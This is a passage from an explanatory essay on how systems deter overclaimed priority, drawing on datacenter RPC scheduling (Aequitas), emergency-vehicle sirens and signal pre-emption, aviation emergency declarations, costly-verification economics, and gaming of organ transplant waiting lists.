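Each machine then uses the measurements to adjust the probability. In the simulations, a call that met its target raised the probability by 0.01, but only once per fixed interval. A call that missed its target lowered it by 0.01 for each packet, so a ten-packet call that missed lowered it by 0.1. Senders with more traffic have more misses, so their probability falls further. It never reaches zero, because a machine with no calls in the top class could not find out that the congestion had passed. The machines do all this without a central controller.

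Zhang and colleagues simulated 33 machines in an overload, with the top priority class requested for 60% of the traffic, the middle for 30% and the lowest for 10%. The table shows the latency, in microseconds, that 99.9% of calls stayed within.

| Class | Target | Without Aequitas | With Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 15 | 83 | 16 |
| Middle | 25 | 129 | 26 |
| Lowest | None | 543 | 236 |

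Even the lowest class got faster, although it had no target and now carried the downgraded calls. Calls in the upper classes finished sooner, so fewer of them competed with the rest.

Under Aequitas, between 23% and 26% of traffic travelled in the top class, whether senders requested it for 25% or 60% of their traffic. Under strict priority, latency became unpredictable as more traffic claimed the top class. In a separate comparison with five earlier systems, 70% of the traffic that requested the top class met its target under Aequitas, compared with 33% to 56% under the others.

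A trial on 20 real machines gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues had production data only for the first phase, which matched labels to calls without limiting the top class. In a sample of 50 clusters (groups of machines that work together), this phase cut the share of mislabelled calls from as much as 80% to nearly zero. The 99th-percentile latency of high-priority calls fell by 10% on average.

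### Does this remove the incentive to overclaim?

Aequitas gives each sender a reason to rank its own calls honestly, but it doesn't make senders honest with one another. In one simulation, two senders shared a line of 100 gigabits per second, and the latency target left room for about 40 gigabits of top-class traffic. One sender requested the top class for 40 gigabits and the other for 80. Each got about 20, so the second sender gained nothing by asking for twice as much.

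Overclaiming could even have hurt the sender. If only 20 of its 80 gigabits were truly critical and the rest were backups, labelling only the critical calls as critical would have put nearly all of them in the top class. Labelling everything as critical made the backups compete with the critical calls for the same places. Each call then had a one-in-four chance of travelling in the top class, and three quarters of the critical calls would have ended up in the lowest class.

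This restraint disappears when a sender has less critical traffic than its fair share. In another run, the first sender requested the top class for only 10 gigabits. Nearly all of its calls got in, and the other sender used the remaining room. If the first sender had also labelled 10 gigabits of backups as critical, they would have gone through quickly too, taking room from the other sender, and the first sender would have faced no penalty.

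Aequitas also does not compare one sender's urgency with another's. If one team's calls have urgency 9 and another's have urgency 1, and both teams label every call critical, they get equal amounts of the top class. In the running example, that is no better than the coin toss. A team might also get more than its share by spreading its calls over more machines, because Aequitas divides capacity between connections and makes no guarantees to teams. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a central server with a quota for each team could provide such guarantees, but leave this to future work.

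"Aequitas: Admission Control for Performance-Critical RPCs in Datacenters" concludes that Aequitas helps solve the race to the top. Its simulations support this for latency, since inflated labels no longer slow down the calls that get into the top class. But the labels still don't show which team's need is greater.

### What the deployment taught

Buckley and colleagues describe introducing the first phase across Google's storage systems over several years. The hardest part by far was persuading teams to accept lower classes for some of their calls. Most teams believed that a lower class meant slower service, and some had carefully tuned their settings to meet their targets.

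A higher priority class was often not faster. One large customer had settled, by trial and error, on putting all its traffic in the middle class. In one busy cluster, that class carried almost 11 times as much traffic as the lowest class but had only four times the weight. Buckley and colleagues relabeled a random half of the customer's calls, and the best-effort calls that moved down to the lowest class became faster. Once all of the customer's calls had the new labels, its non-critical calls, which stayed in the middle class, spent 31% less time in the network.

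They explain that a customer should compare how much service each class offers per unit of traffic. In their example, the higher class has six times the weight of the lower one but 14 times the traffic, so a customer gains by moving some of its traffic to the lower class. Some of the Google teams that overstated their priority were hurting themselves, unlike the agents in the running example, and a measurement was enough for them to see it.

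The change did not benefit everyone. The team accidentally switched off the new labels for one large query service, which allowed a clean comparison when they were restored. Each hour, the team recorded the latency that 99% of calls stayed within. For critical calls, the average of these hourly figures fell by 4% and the highest fell by 36%. For non-critical calls, the highest fell by 69%, but the average rose by 16%. Non-critical calls had sometimes been faster than critical ones before the change, but afterwards they were always slower, as intended.

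The new labels still depend on users' claims. Each storage system lets its users set the priority of their calls, and Aequitas turns that priority into a network class, so a team that wants faster service could start marking more of its calls as critical. Buckley and colleagues mention that one user's critical traffic grew fivefold during the rollout, which made measurement harder. They give no cause, and ordinary growth would look the same as inflation in the traffic figures. When they wrote, about 72% of calls to Spanner, one of Google's main databases, had the right class. Some customers had negotiated complicated exceptions with other teams and remained outside the scheme.

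### Quotas for high priority

Google limits how much traffic each application can send at each priority level between its data centres, where capacity is scarcer than within them. When demand exceeds capacity, the system may move traffic to a lower level. Buckley and colleagues note that these downgrades don't yet depend on what the application is doing, so an important call can be downgraded as easily as a trivial one.

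Systems that schedule jobs on clusters can also limit high-priority jobs. The Kubernetes manual advises administrators to set quotas so that users can't give every job the highest priority. An administrator divides the cluster into namespaces, often one for each team, and can set a separate quota for each priority class in each namespace. For example, the administrator might allow a team ten high-priority jobs at a time. The administrator can also bar a class from every namespace that has no quota for it, so that a new team can't use high priority until it has a quota.

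Aequitas would let a team's eleventh high-priority job run in a lower class, but Kubernetes rejects any job over the limit of ten. The team then has to wait for a place or resubmit the job with a lower priority. Each high-priority job takes a place that another of the team's jobs might need, so the team has to decide which jobs are most urgent. The administrator still has to decide whether ten is the right limit for the team, and will probably have to rely on what the team says it needs.

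## Why do drivers not all claim to be ambulances?

Most drivers never claim to be ambulances because the law reserves sirens and flashing emergency lights for certain vehicles, and everyone nearby can see and hear an impostor. A driver who switches on a siren claims top priority, and other drivers have to give way without knowing whether the claim is true. Traffic law therefore relies on *credentials*, which prove that someone has the right to make a particular claim. Computer networks mostly let anyone claim a high priority and instead limit how much traffic can use it.

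### Who may use a siren

In New York, the driver of an authorised emergency vehicle may pass a red light after slowing down, exceed the speed limit if this endangers nobody, and ignore rules about the direction of travel. Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1104* also requires all these drivers except the police to sound a siren, horn or bell as reasonably necessary and carry a red lamp visible from 500 feet away. These signals make the privileges hard to use in secret.

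The privileges apply only during an "emergency operation". The New York State Senate's *Emergency operation* covers chasing a suspect, moving prisoners, answering a fire alarm or police call, and carrying a sick or injured person. Crews delivering blood or organs qualify only if there is an imminent health risk. An ambulance carrying a patient does not have to meet that condition, so it qualifies even if the patient only has a sprained ankle. The return trip does not count as an emergency operation.

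Emergency drivers must still drive with due regard for everyone's safety, but in a lawsuit they are liable only for reckless disregard of it. Recklessness requires conscious indifference to a risk that makes harm highly probable. Chief Judge Wilson (2026) applied this standard for New York's highest court in *Granath v Monroe County*. A deputy sheriff responding to a car crash had driven through a red light and hit a couple's car. The court assumed that she had used neither siren nor horn and had not seen the traffic on the couple's side. Six of the seven judges still found no recklessness, because she had slowed down, stopped, turned on her emergency lights and waited for traffic from the other direction to yield. Judge Rivera, dissenting, would have left the question to a jury.

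The couple accepted that the trip was an emergency operation, so nobody had to show that the crash needed such a fast response. The deputies testified that their department required them to radio "Code 77" to the dispatcher when they began emergency driving, which would create a record of each claim. The deputy had not done so, but this did not affect the outcome.

These New York rules hold drivers responsible for dangerous driving under a siren, but contain no penalty for using the siren to carry a patient with a minor injury. California's wording comes closer to banning exaggerated claims of urgency. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21055* forbids emergency drivers from sounding a siren except when the section requires it, and Public.Law's *CA Veh Code Section 21056* leaves them responsible for "an arbitrary exercise of the privileges".

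Britain also controls the equipment itself. *The Road Vehicles Lighting Regulations 1989* ban almost all other vehicles from carrying a blue beacon or anything that resembles one, whether or not it works. The police can therefore enforce the rule against a parked vehicle, without catching the driver using the light. Some people fit blue beacons anyway. *How to stay compliant with aftermarket light products* (2026), from Britain's vehicle standards agency, DVSA, reported "a concerning increase" in heavy lorries with them.

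The *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* exempts British crews from speed limits, but only when keeping to the limit would be likely to hinder their work. The driver has to judge that need on the spot. *Comply with road safety regulations*, guidance from the National Fire Chiefs Council, points out that the laws against dangerous and careless driving still apply to crews as they do to the public.

### Sirens on routine calls

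Ambulance crews in the United States use lights and sirens on most of their calls. *Using Red Lights and Sirens for Emergency Ambulance Response* covers 5,977,612 emergency calls from 2018. Crews responded to 85.8% of them with lights and sirens, but only 6.9% of all the calls led to a potentially life-saving intervention, even under a liberal definition that included some advance warnings to hospitals. Among cardiac arrests, the share was 45%. *A National Assessment of EMS Performance at the Response and Agency Level* (Redlener, 2024) covers 26.5 million responses from 2019, of which crews recorded only 12% as initial responses without lights and siren. *Sirens loud, ineffective and risky, experts say* cites an earlier report by the physician Douglas Kupas that put average use at up to 77.5% between 2010 and 2015.

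The 2018 figures imply that at most about 8% (6.9/85.8) of siren responses led to a potentially life-saving intervention, even if crews used sirens on every such call. Someone who already knows that an ambulance is answering an emergency call therefore learns almost nothing from its siren, which raises the chance of such an intervention from 6.9% to at most 8%. A driver who does not yet know what kind of vehicle is approaching learns much more from the siren, because private cars rarely carry anyone in that much danger.

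Suppose, in a variation on the running example, that ambulances have urgency 9 with probability 0.25 and urgency 1 otherwise, while private cars always have urgency 1. When an ambulance meets a private car, letting the ambulance go first serves an average urgency of 3, which is the best possible result, compared with 2 for a coin toss. But when two ambulances meet with their sirens on, they are like two agents that both claim 9, and a coin toss has to decide between them. Real private cars also make urgent trips sometimes, for example with a woman in labour, and a system of credentials gives them no way to claim priority.

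Ambulance crews can overuse sirens without lying. They set out with little more than the caller's description, which may have made a minor problem sound like a heart attack. Missing a real emergency is also worse than rushing to a false one. Habit plays a part too. According to the Arkansas EMS Advisory Committee's *Reduction of Red Lights and Siren Responses to 911 Calls* (2026), many ambulance systems default to emergency driving for a large share of calls, even when the patient's condition is not time-critical. The committee wants services to sort calls by need and monitor how often they use sirens.

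Hospital records can help show whether an ambulance needed its siren. In *Lights and Siren Transport and the Need for Hospital Intervention*, Bertholet, Pasquier and colleagues (2020) looked at whether patients brought in with lights and siren received a time-critical treatment within 15 minutes of reaching a Swiss hospital. They call a siren trip without such a treatment *overtriage*. An ambulance service could calculate each crew's overtriage rate, although a high rate might be due to vague calls rather than exaggeration.

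Crews share the risk of crashing when they use a siren, which ought to discourage overuse. According to the National Safety Council's *Emergency Vehicles*, ambulances crash 4.6 times per 100,000 responses without lights and sirens and 5.5 times with them. The difference is one crash in about 110,000 responses, too small for a crew to notice from its own experience. Across the 26.5 million responses in Redlener's data, it would mean about 200 extra crashes a year if the siren accounts for the whole difference. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* gives a larger effect, with sirens more than doubling the crash rate. The Council's figures cover driving to calls, while the stroke study covers taking patients to hospital, which may explain the gap.

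Minutes matter for some patients. The stroke study cites an estimate that each minute saved before a procedure to remove a clot adds a week of functional independence. Among the patients it studied, those who came with lights and sirens had a brain scan sooner after arrival, but did not get clot-dissolving drugs or the clot-removal procedure any sooner.

### Traffic lights that obeyed any emitter

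Many American traffic lights can turn green for an approaching fire engine, a feature engineers call *signal pre-emption*. In the best-known optical system, Opticom, an emitter on the vehicle flashes at a set rate, and a receiver at the crossing detects the flashes and changes the lights. Early receivers responded to any emitter that flashed at the right rate, so anyone who had one could change the lights. By the early 2000s, private drivers could buy one online for a few hundred dollars. An emitter can use infrared light, which other drivers cannot see, so it attracts less attention than a false siren.

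In 2005 Congress made this a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly sells an emitter to a "nonqualifying user" faces up to a year in prison, and a nonqualifying user who operates one without authority faces up to six months. People qualify if they act for a public agency or a company legally authorized to provide services such as policing, ambulances, public transport or road maintenance. The offence depends on who the user is, so an on-duty ambulance crew that turned the lights green for a routine trip would not commit it.

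Catching outsiders took some luck. City engineers in Longmont, Colorado, noticed that traffic lights kept behaving oddly when a particular pickup was nearby. In 2006 police gave its driver a $50 ticket for changing the lights with an emitter he had bought on eBay for $100, which he said had paid for itself in two years.

Coded emitters make such cheating harder. Each one adds an identity number to its flashes, and a city can set its receivers to ignore unlisted numbers and log the rest. The log can expose a crew that requests a green light on every trip, but it does not show which trips were urgent. Anyone who records a fixed code may also be able to reuse it.

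### Signed requests from connected vehicles

Connected vehicles exchange radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment. IEEE 1609.2 in the United States and the ETSI standards in Europe protect these messages with digital signatures. An authority issues a certificate to the vehicle's radio unit, which signs each message with a secret key. Any receiver can use the certificate to check the signature without knowing the key. A cheat who copies the certificate can't sign new messages, because that requires the key.

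The certificate also lists which kinds of message the vehicle may send and what it may request in them. For the status messages that European vehicles broadcast up to ten times a second, the list is a string of yes-or-no entries, with separate ones for using emergency status, requesting right of way and requesting free passage at a traffic light.

When a request for a green light arrives, the receiver at the crossing checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate has not expired and that a trusted authority issued it. It then checks that the certificate permits the request. If an ordinary car asks for a green light as an ambulance, the receiver ignores the request because the car's certificate lacks that permission.

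These checks prove that the vehicle has the right to make a request, but not that its trip is urgent. An ambulance carrying a patient in cardiac arrest and another going back to its station can both send requests that pass every check. In Flanders, the road authority decides how important each request is. It could rank fire engines above buses, but the certificates would not help it choose between two fire engines.

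A dispatch centre could in principle add its own signed statement about each trip, such as the category it gave the call. The driver, who gains from a green light, would then no longer make the decision. But the statement would be only as accurate as the caller's description.

### Emergencies in the air

Any pilot can declare an emergency by radio, normally by repeating "Mayday" three times. Air traffic controllers give that aircraft top priority at once, because they have no time to examine the claim and a mistaken refusal could kill everyone on board.

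Pilots who declare an emergency may have to justify it afterwards. Under US federal rules, a pilot may break any flight rule to the extent that an emergency requires, but must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one. Air traffic control can also demand a detailed report within 48 hours from a pilot who received priority. Controllers know which aircraft made the claim, and a pilot who made a false one could lose their licence. How often declarations need to be investigated and how heavy the penalty should be depend on how much a pilot could gain from a false declaration.

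Failing to declare an emergency can be more dangerous than exaggerating one. On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island after a failed landing attempt at New York's Kennedy airport. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. Bad weather had slowed traffic, and controllers had kept the aircraft circling for a total of 77 minutes. The crew told controllers that they needed "priority" and later that they were running out of fuel, but they never declared an emergency. After the failed landing, the captain told the first officer to declare one, and the first officer wrongly told him he had.

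The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to communicate the emergency. It also listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor.

In the running example, always claiming 1 against an honest opponent reduces the average urgency served as much as always claiming 9 does. But inflation raises an agent's own average gain, while always claiming 1 halves it. Self-interest should therefore be enough to prevent underclaiming, yet the crew of flight 52 had strong reasons to speak up and did not do so clearly. Penalties can make underclaiming more likely, because a pilot who expects trouble over a declaration that later looks unnecessary has a reason to wait.

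International rules now give pilots standard phrases for low fuel. "Minimum fuel" means the aircraft can accept little further delay, but it is not a request for priority. "Mayday fuel" declares an emergency because the aircraft will land with less than its final reserve, which for a jet is enough for 30 minutes of flying. Pilots no longer have to judge how alarming a word like "priority" will sound, and an investigator can check a "mayday fuel" call by measuring the fuel left in the tanks.

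### Cars without credentials

Two private cars at a crossing have no credentials to show. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when such cars tell the software at the crossing what time they would like to pass. The car that reports the earlier time goes first, at that time, and the other follows as soon as the crossing is clear. A coin toss settles ties. Each car wants to pass as close as possible to its desired time, and being early is as bad as being late. The penalty grows faster than the deviation, and might be its square, for example.

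Cars have some reason not to exaggerate if they must pass at exactly the time the software allocates, because a car that reports too early a time then has to pass too early. Sayin and colleagues point out that without this rule, a car could report that it wants to pass "now" and hold the crossing until it arrived.

Suppose two cars both want to pass at second 10, and each needs 4 seconds to cross. If both are honest, one passes at 10 and the other at 14. Either car could do better by reporting 9.9, because it would then go first and be only a tenth of a second early. The other car would then do better by reporting 9.8, and so on. The undercutting stops at 8, if both cars can arrive that early. One car then passes at 8 and the other at 12, each 2 seconds from its desired time, so neither gains by going lower.

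In this case the false reports improve the result. The two cars' total squared inconvenience is 0 + 16 = 16 with honest reports and 4 + 4 = 8 with false ones. The software never schedules a car before its reported time, so the cars can share the inconvenience equally only if they report times earlier than they prefer.

The outcome is harder to predict if one car cannot arrive early. Suppose the second car can't reach the crossing before 9.5. Then every time from 8 up to 9.5 has an equilibrium in which the first car reports that time and the second reports a moment later. The second car may report 8.1, a time it could not meet, because this pushes the first car to go at 8 and lets the second pass at about 12. In other situations, the car that wanted to pass later goes first. With so many equilibria, each car may act on a different one, so that their reports together do not form an equilibrium.

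Sayin and colleagues propose a program that does the strategic reporting for both cars. Each car gives the program its earliest possible time and its desired time. The program finds the equilibrium with the lowest total cost and submits the corresponding reports. They call this rule strategy-proof, or truthful.

A simple case contradicts them. Suppose again that crossing takes 4 seconds, but the cars' desired passing times are 9 and 10 seconds, and both could arrive much earlier. If we ignore the tiny safety gap between cars, the program sends the first car at 7.5 seconds and the second at 11.5, each 1.5 seconds from its desired time. If the second car falsely reports a desired time of 9.5 seconds, the program sends the cars at 7.25 and 11.25 seconds. The second car is then only 1.25 seconds late, and the first is 1.75 seconds early.

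Their argument relies on the *revelation principle*, a theorem about replacing an equilibrium with a mechanism that plays it for honest agents. The theorem applies when each agent's strategy depends only on what that agent knows. But in these equilibria, each car's report also depends on the other car's times, so lying to the mechanism can change which equilibrium it plays.

The model also leaves out differences in urgency by assuming that a given delay is equally bad for both cars. Even a version of the rule that gave cars no reason to lie would treat the car with the airport passenger the same as the empty car going home.

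## When is it worth checking claims and punishing false ones?

Checking claims is worthwhile when honest claims add more value than the checks use up, and when the expected penalty for lying exceeds the gain. Credentials show which agents may claim urgency, while an *audit* uses some resources to check whether the claimed need was real.

### How large a penalty deters a lie

A calm agent in the running example gains 0.5 by falsely claiming 9. Suppose the arbiter audits a randomly chosen share q of all claims of 9, including those that lose, and every liar it catches pays F. A false claim then costs q × F on average, so a calm agent stays honest when

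q × F > 0.5.

An accurate audit does not penalize an agent whose need is urgent. A false claim gains an agent 0.5 whatever the other agent does, so honesty is best whether or not the other agent is honest.

An operator that audits half of the urgent claims needs a penalty just above 1 to deter false ones, since a calm agent gains 1 from getting the resource. If it audits only one claim in 100, the penalty must be above 50. Honest agents make 50 urgent claims in 100 meetings, so auditing half of them takes 25 checks, while auditing one in 100 takes one check every 200 meetings. Honest claims add 1.5 in value per meeting, so the frequent audits are worthwhile if each uses up less than 6 in value, and the rare ones if each uses up less than 300.

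By this arithmetic, audits should be very rare and the penalty F enormous, because honest agents never incur it, but in practice F is limited. An agent can lose at most what it owns plus the value of its future access, and one that can return under a new name loses little even from a ban. Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the offence. Random audits of language-model agents work only if the penalty affects their choices. The operator may also be tempted to stop auditing, since audits of honest agents never find anything.

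Auditing only the winning claims requires fewer checks but makes honesty more fragile. Against an honest opponent, a calm agent wins with probability 0.375 if it tells the truth and 0.875 if it lies. Lying is unattractive when 0.875 × (1 − qF) < 0.375, so qF must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. Against an opponent that always claims 9, an honest calm agent never wins, so lying is worthwhile until qF reaches 1. When qF is between 0.57 and 1, universal honesty and universal inflation are both equilibria, so agents that already inflate their claims may continue after such audits begin.

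### Checking before handing over the resource

Sometimes the only penalty available is to refuse the resource. Economists call the study of claims that cost money to check *costly verification*. Robert Townsend began this work in 1979 with a model of one agent in which money could change hands. In a loan, for example, the borrower knows its own profits, and the lender can pay to inspect the books. The lender needs to inspect them only when the borrower says it can't repay in full, because a borrower gains nothing by exaggerating its ability to pay.

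*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) removes monetary transfers and adds competing agents. Its examples include a government choosing a town for a new hospital and a dean deciding which department gets a new post. Every agent wants the resource, and only they know how much good it would do if they received it. The designer can pay for a check that always reveals the truth.

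The best rule names one *favoured agent* in advance and sets a threshold. If no other agent claims more than the threshold, the favoured agent gets the resource and the designer checks nobody. If another agent does, the designer checks whoever made the highest claim, which may be the favoured agent, and hands over the resource if the claim is true. (This is the version for equal checking costs. If costs differ, the designer subtracts each agent's cost from its claim before comparing.)

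Ben-Porath and colleagues explain the rule by improving a simpler one, in which the designer always checks the highest claim and refuses liars. Agents are then honest, but every allocation requires a check. When the highest claimed value is less than the cost of a check, the designer does better to skip the check and give the resource to nobody. Giving it to a randomly chosen agent is better still, and gives nobody a reason to lie.

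The designer can always choose the same agent, A, in those cases. If all the others make low claims, A then gets the resource whatever it claims, so the designer no longer needs to check A even when A's claim is high. This saves checks without changing who gets the resource. The only remaining step is to choose the best threshold.

In the running example, A is the favoured agent and B is the other. If B claims 1, A gets the resource without a check. If B claims 9, the arbiter checks the claim and gives B the resource if it is true. B is urgent in a quarter of meetings, and in the rest the resource goes to A, whose urgency averages 3. The average urgency served is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.5, as much as an all-knowing planner could achieve, with a check in a quarter of meetings.

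Checking every winning claim of 9 would require a check in 43.75% of meetings. If each check reduces the value by 2, the favoured-agent rule leaves an average of 4 per meeting, compared with 3.625 for checking every winning claim of 9 and 3 for a coin toss. If each check reduces the value by more than 6, the coin toss is better than either rule.

Neither agent gains by a false claim, whatever the other does. A's claim has no effect, and B gets nothing on a calm day whether it lies or not. Although the arbiter favours A, both agents average 2.25 per meeting, because B wins only when its urgency is 9. The arbiter can also toss a coin before each meeting to decide which agent to favour, without losing efficiency.

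With more than two levels of urgency, the designer has to accept some mistakes to save on checks. Suppose urgency can be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and a check costs 0.8. The best threshold t* solves

E(t) = E(max(t, t*)) − c,

where t is the favoured agent's urgency, c is the cost of a check and E means the average. Here t* is 4. If B claims exactly 4, giving the resource to A unchecked serves 5 on average. Asking A for a claim and checking the higher of the two serves 5.8 on average but costs 0.8, so the two options are equally good. When B's urgency is 3 and A's is 0, the resource goes to A, because finding out would cost too much on average.

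Without money, a designer can deter a liar only by taking away a chance of winning that the liar would otherwise have had. A calm agent who is not the favourite has no such chance, so the designer must check every winning high claim from agents other than the favourite. The designer could instead treat both agents alike, serve the higher claim, and check four in seven of the winning claims of 9, taking the resource back from liars. In the running example, that also averages one check every four meetings. This is consistent with the theorem that every optimal rule is equivalent to a favoured-agent rule or a random mixture of several. The original proof is complex, and *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simpler one.

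If the agents are otherwise alike, the best one to favour is the one that is hardest to check. This makes sense for a designer who treats the difficulty of checking each agent as fixed. But an agent never does worse by being the favourite, so it would have a reason to make itself hard to check.

### When a liar keeps part of the gain

Cars at a crossing can't wait for an investigation, and nobody can take back a turn once a car has used it. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study free, accurate checks made after the allocation, where the penalty can destroy only a fixed share of what the winner gained. For example, a college can withdraw the rest of a scholarship but not the part a student has already used. This share can also account for the chance that the check fails or that a court sides with the liar.

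If the highest claim wins and urgency can take any value in a range, everyone claims the maximum despite the penalty. An agent with very low urgency almost never wins honestly, so it prefers to inflate its claim for a fair chance of keeping part of the prize. Agents with moderate urgency then start losing to these agents and inflate their claims too, and eventually so do agents with high urgency.

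To prevent this, the designer has to give low claims a reasonable chance of winning. If the penalty destroys a share s of the prize, the lowest claim must win at least (1 − s) times as often as the highest. In the running example, serving the higher claim works if s is at least 4/7, the same threshold as for audits of winning claims.

Suppose the penalty destroys only half of the prize. The arbiter can then serve the higher claim in 90% of mixed pairs and the lower claim in 10%. A calm agent wins with probability 0.4 and an urgent one with probability 0.8. A calm agent that lied would win with probability 0.8 but keep only half of the prize, so it would gain nothing. This holds only if the other agent is honest. The average urgency served is 4.2, which is 0.3 below the ideal.

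More competition for the resource doesn't make up for a weak penalty. With 100 agents, a planner who knew everyone's urgency would almost always find an agent with urgency 9 to serve. But if the penalty destroys half the prize, each calm agent must have at least half an urgent agent's chance. There are about three calm agents for every urgent one, so 60% of allocations go to calm agents, and the average urgency served is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2 again.

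For large groups, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's best rule is to draw the winner from a shortlist that includes everyone who claims to be above a threshold and a random selection of the others. For small groups, the highest claim wins, but the designer treats all claims above a ceiling as equal to each other, and likewise all claims below a floor.

### False urgency on the liver list

Transplant waiting lists offer evidence because doctors supply the facts that set a patient's priority, and the doctors' hospital performs the transplant if the patient gets the organ. Until March 2002, American liver patients in intensive care ranked ahead of other patients in their area. After that, priority depended on a score calculated from three blood measurements, which are much harder to manipulate than the decision to put a patient in intensive care.

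Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared the year before the change with the year after, covering about 10,600 transplants in 50 areas. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker after the change. The share fell from 26.8% to 14.1% in areas where centres competed for the same livers, and from 13.8% to 10.4% in areas with only one centre. Before the change, intensive-care recipients were also less sick in the competitive areas than elsewhere, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

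Snyder cites newspaper reports that some patients supposedly in intensive care at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner at a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the public health insurer, fined the university $2 million.

Yet Snyder found no sign that the manipulation sent livers to less sick patients. Even at the upper end of one estimate, each additional centre in an area would have changed recipients' expected one-year survival by only about 0.3%. Each centre probably moved its own sickest patients up the waiting list, so the exaggerations largely cancelled out. But the unnecessary stays wasted expensive intensive care. Snyder cautions that the number of centres in an area is not random, so the study can't prove that competition caused the manipulation.

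*Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage gaming* (2004) found a similar pattern in heart transplants, with centres that faced more competition listing more patients in the most urgent category. After clearer listing criteria took effect in 1999, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. In both cases the rule-makers changed what counted as evidence of urgency, without relying on heavier penalties for lying.

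### Treatment that raises a patient's rank

A hospital can raise a patient's priority without making a false statement. In October 2018, the American heart transplant list went from three levels of urgency to six, and a patient's level came to depend heavily on treatment. Patients with a balloon pump, a device in the main artery that helps the heart, could qualify for status 2, the second-highest level, if they also met criteria for the severity of their heart failure.

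*Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,567 patients who joined the list in the months after the change with 1,606 who had joined in the same months a year earlier. The study assigned each earlier patient the level they would have had under the new rules. The share of patients in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher in the later group than in the earlier one. Use of balloon pumps rose by 4 points, while use of low-dose heart-strengthening drugs, which gave patients less priority, fell by 18.

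Doctors might have used more pumps anyway as the technology spread. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) tested this with a comparison group. At seven American transplant centres, the share of patients with a dangerously weak heart who received a temporary support device rose from 25.4% to 42.6% after the change. At seven other hospitals, which were either in Canada or did no transplants, the share barely moved, from 24.5% to 24.1%. General medical progress should have affected both groups, though the study covered only 384 admissions.

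Balloon pumps also seem to have moved patients up the waiting list who don't usually benefit from them. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at people with stiff or thickened heart muscle and people born with heart defects. Most were in status 4 when they joined the list but tended to be in status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps.

An audit of the hospital's statements would not have caught this, because the patients really did have the pumps. It would take a judgement about whether the patient needed the pump, and doctors can reasonably disagree about that. The higher rank may also have been medically justified in some cases. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that fewer high-urgency patients died or deteriorated while waiting after the 2018 change, and that survival three years after the transplant was similar. (It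 left out patients on heart-lung machines.)

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the lists, responded by tightening the criteria. Its *Heart Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for August lists 17 September 2025 as the start date for stricter status 2 rules on balloon pumps and similar devices. At the September meeting, some committee members noted that patients who no longer qualified might need exception requests to reach status 3 (OPTN, *Heart Committee Meeting Summary*, 2025). Stricter rules can therefore shift claims to a route that depends more on doctors' arguments.

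### Reviews that come too late

In an exception request, a hospital asks a regional board to treat a patient waiting for a heart transplant as more urgent than the standard criteria imply. The patient gets the higher rank as soon as the hospital files the request, and the board reviews it later. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined 8,269 patients with such requests between October 2018 and the end of 2023 and found that 25.2% received a transplant before the board had received their request.

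Boards approved 96.9% of requests. But 115 patients received hearts on requests that boards later denied, when the transplants could no longer be undone. Ahn and colleagues estimate that without the higher ranks, the system could have offered those hearts to 7,381 other candidates. A denial does not prove dishonesty, since a doctor may sincerely overestimate a patient's need. Still, if a hospital expects a heart within days, a later review does almost nothing to deter inflated requests unless it carries a penalty beyond denial.

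Ahn and colleagues recommend reviewing requests in advance, as a national board has done for livers since 2019. They report that the liver board reached decisions faster and approved fewer requests, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. The risk is that a patient dies during the review. Only 1.1% of the heart patients died or became too ill for a transplant before the board received their request, but this is only partly reassuring because those patients already had the higher rank and many received a heart within days. The liver results are better evidence that advance review can be safe.

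### Unverifiable needs and honest mistakes

Audits are hardest to use when urgency leaves no evidence. Once a patient has a new heart, nobody can observe how long that patient would have lived without it. A reviewer can still compare death rates between groups of patients. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that exception patients in statuses 1 and 2, the most urgent levels, died less often while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria for those levels. In statuses 3 and 4, exception patients died more often. Their death rates were still roughly appropriate to their levels, which suggests that most exceptions were not greatly exaggerated. But this kind of comparison can't show which individual claims were false, and death rates on the list also depend on how quickly patients receive transplants.

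Penalties can also fall on honest mistakes. Suppose an agent in the running example isn't sure how urgent its need is, and thinks it is 9 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Its expected urgency is 1 + 8p, so claiming 9 gains it 0.5 × (1 + 8p). If an audit punishes every wrong claim, the agent's expected penalty is qF × (1 − p). The table shows how sure the agent has to be before claiming 9 is worthwhile.

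| Expected penalty for a wrong claim (qF) | Agent claims 9 if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 92% |

Claiming 9 raises an agent's chance of winning by 50 percentage points and lowers the other agent's by the same amount. The other agent's urgency averages 3, and the claimant's expected urgency is 1 + 8p, where p is the chance that its urgency is 9 rather than 1. The claim therefore raises the total urgency served when p is above 25%, and an expected penalty of 2 for a false claim makes agents claim 9 only above that threshold. A penalty of 0.6 deters deliberate liars but lets an agent claim top priority on a 2% suspicion. Ambulance crews may similarly use sirens on calls that are very unlikely to be critical. A penalty of 50 deters even agents that are 90% sure of an emergency from claiming 9.

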